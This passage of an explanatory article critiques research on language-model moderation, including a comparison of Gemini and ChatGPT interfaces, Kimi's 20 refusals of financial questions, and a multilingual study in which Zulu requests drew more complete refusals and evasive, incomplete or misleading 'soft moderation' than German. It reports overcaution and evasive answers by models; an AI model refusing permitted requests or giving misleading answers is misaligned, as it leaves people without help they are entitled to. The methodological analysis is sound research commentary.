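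Even with perfect judging, the study couldn't have shown what caused the differences between Gemini's and ChatGPT's interfaces. The researchers gave the same opening instruction on both routes, but as a system prompt on one and as part of the user's message on the other. The websites may also have added their own instructions. The researchers included no harmless statements as controls and collected only one answer to each statement per route. Sending each statement twice through the same route would have shown how often a judge finds one answer stricter when the two differ only by chance. Kimi's 20 refusals of financial questions were easier to interpret, because Kimi answered each of those questions on another route.

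### Why Zulu speakers may get more evasive answers

The language of a request can matter as much as the route by which it reaches the model. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements in 13 languages. They separated complete refusals from "soft moderation", which includes evasive, incomplete and misleading answers.

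| Language | Complete refusals (%) | Soft moderation (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| German | 13.3 | 14.3 | 27.6 |

Portuguese had the lowest total, at 22.4 percent. The researchers propose that incomplete training data or intentional bias could explain the gap between Zulu and German. They later expand on the first explanation, suggesting that a model trained on little Zulu text might be more cautious because it has less information about what Zulu speakers would find offensive. Models also split words into fragments, and some fragments of long Zulu words might resemble forbidden terms.

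Incomplete data is the more plausible cause, since the paper gives no reason why so many companies would want to restrict Zulu speakers. But the researchers didn't test either possibility. Their definition of soft moderation also includes irrelevant answers and requests for clarification, so a model that misunderstood a Zulu sentence could count as moderating it. If the AI judges understand Zulu less well than German, they may add more errors.

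Asking harmless questions in both languages would be a useful control. If models also gave irrelevant answers to Zulu questions about cooking or football, poor command of the language would explain much of the gap. If they answered those questions well and gave evasive answers only on sensitive subjects, caution would be a more likely explanation. Even then, an auditor would need to compare several languages with little training data before concluding that anyone had singled out Zulu.
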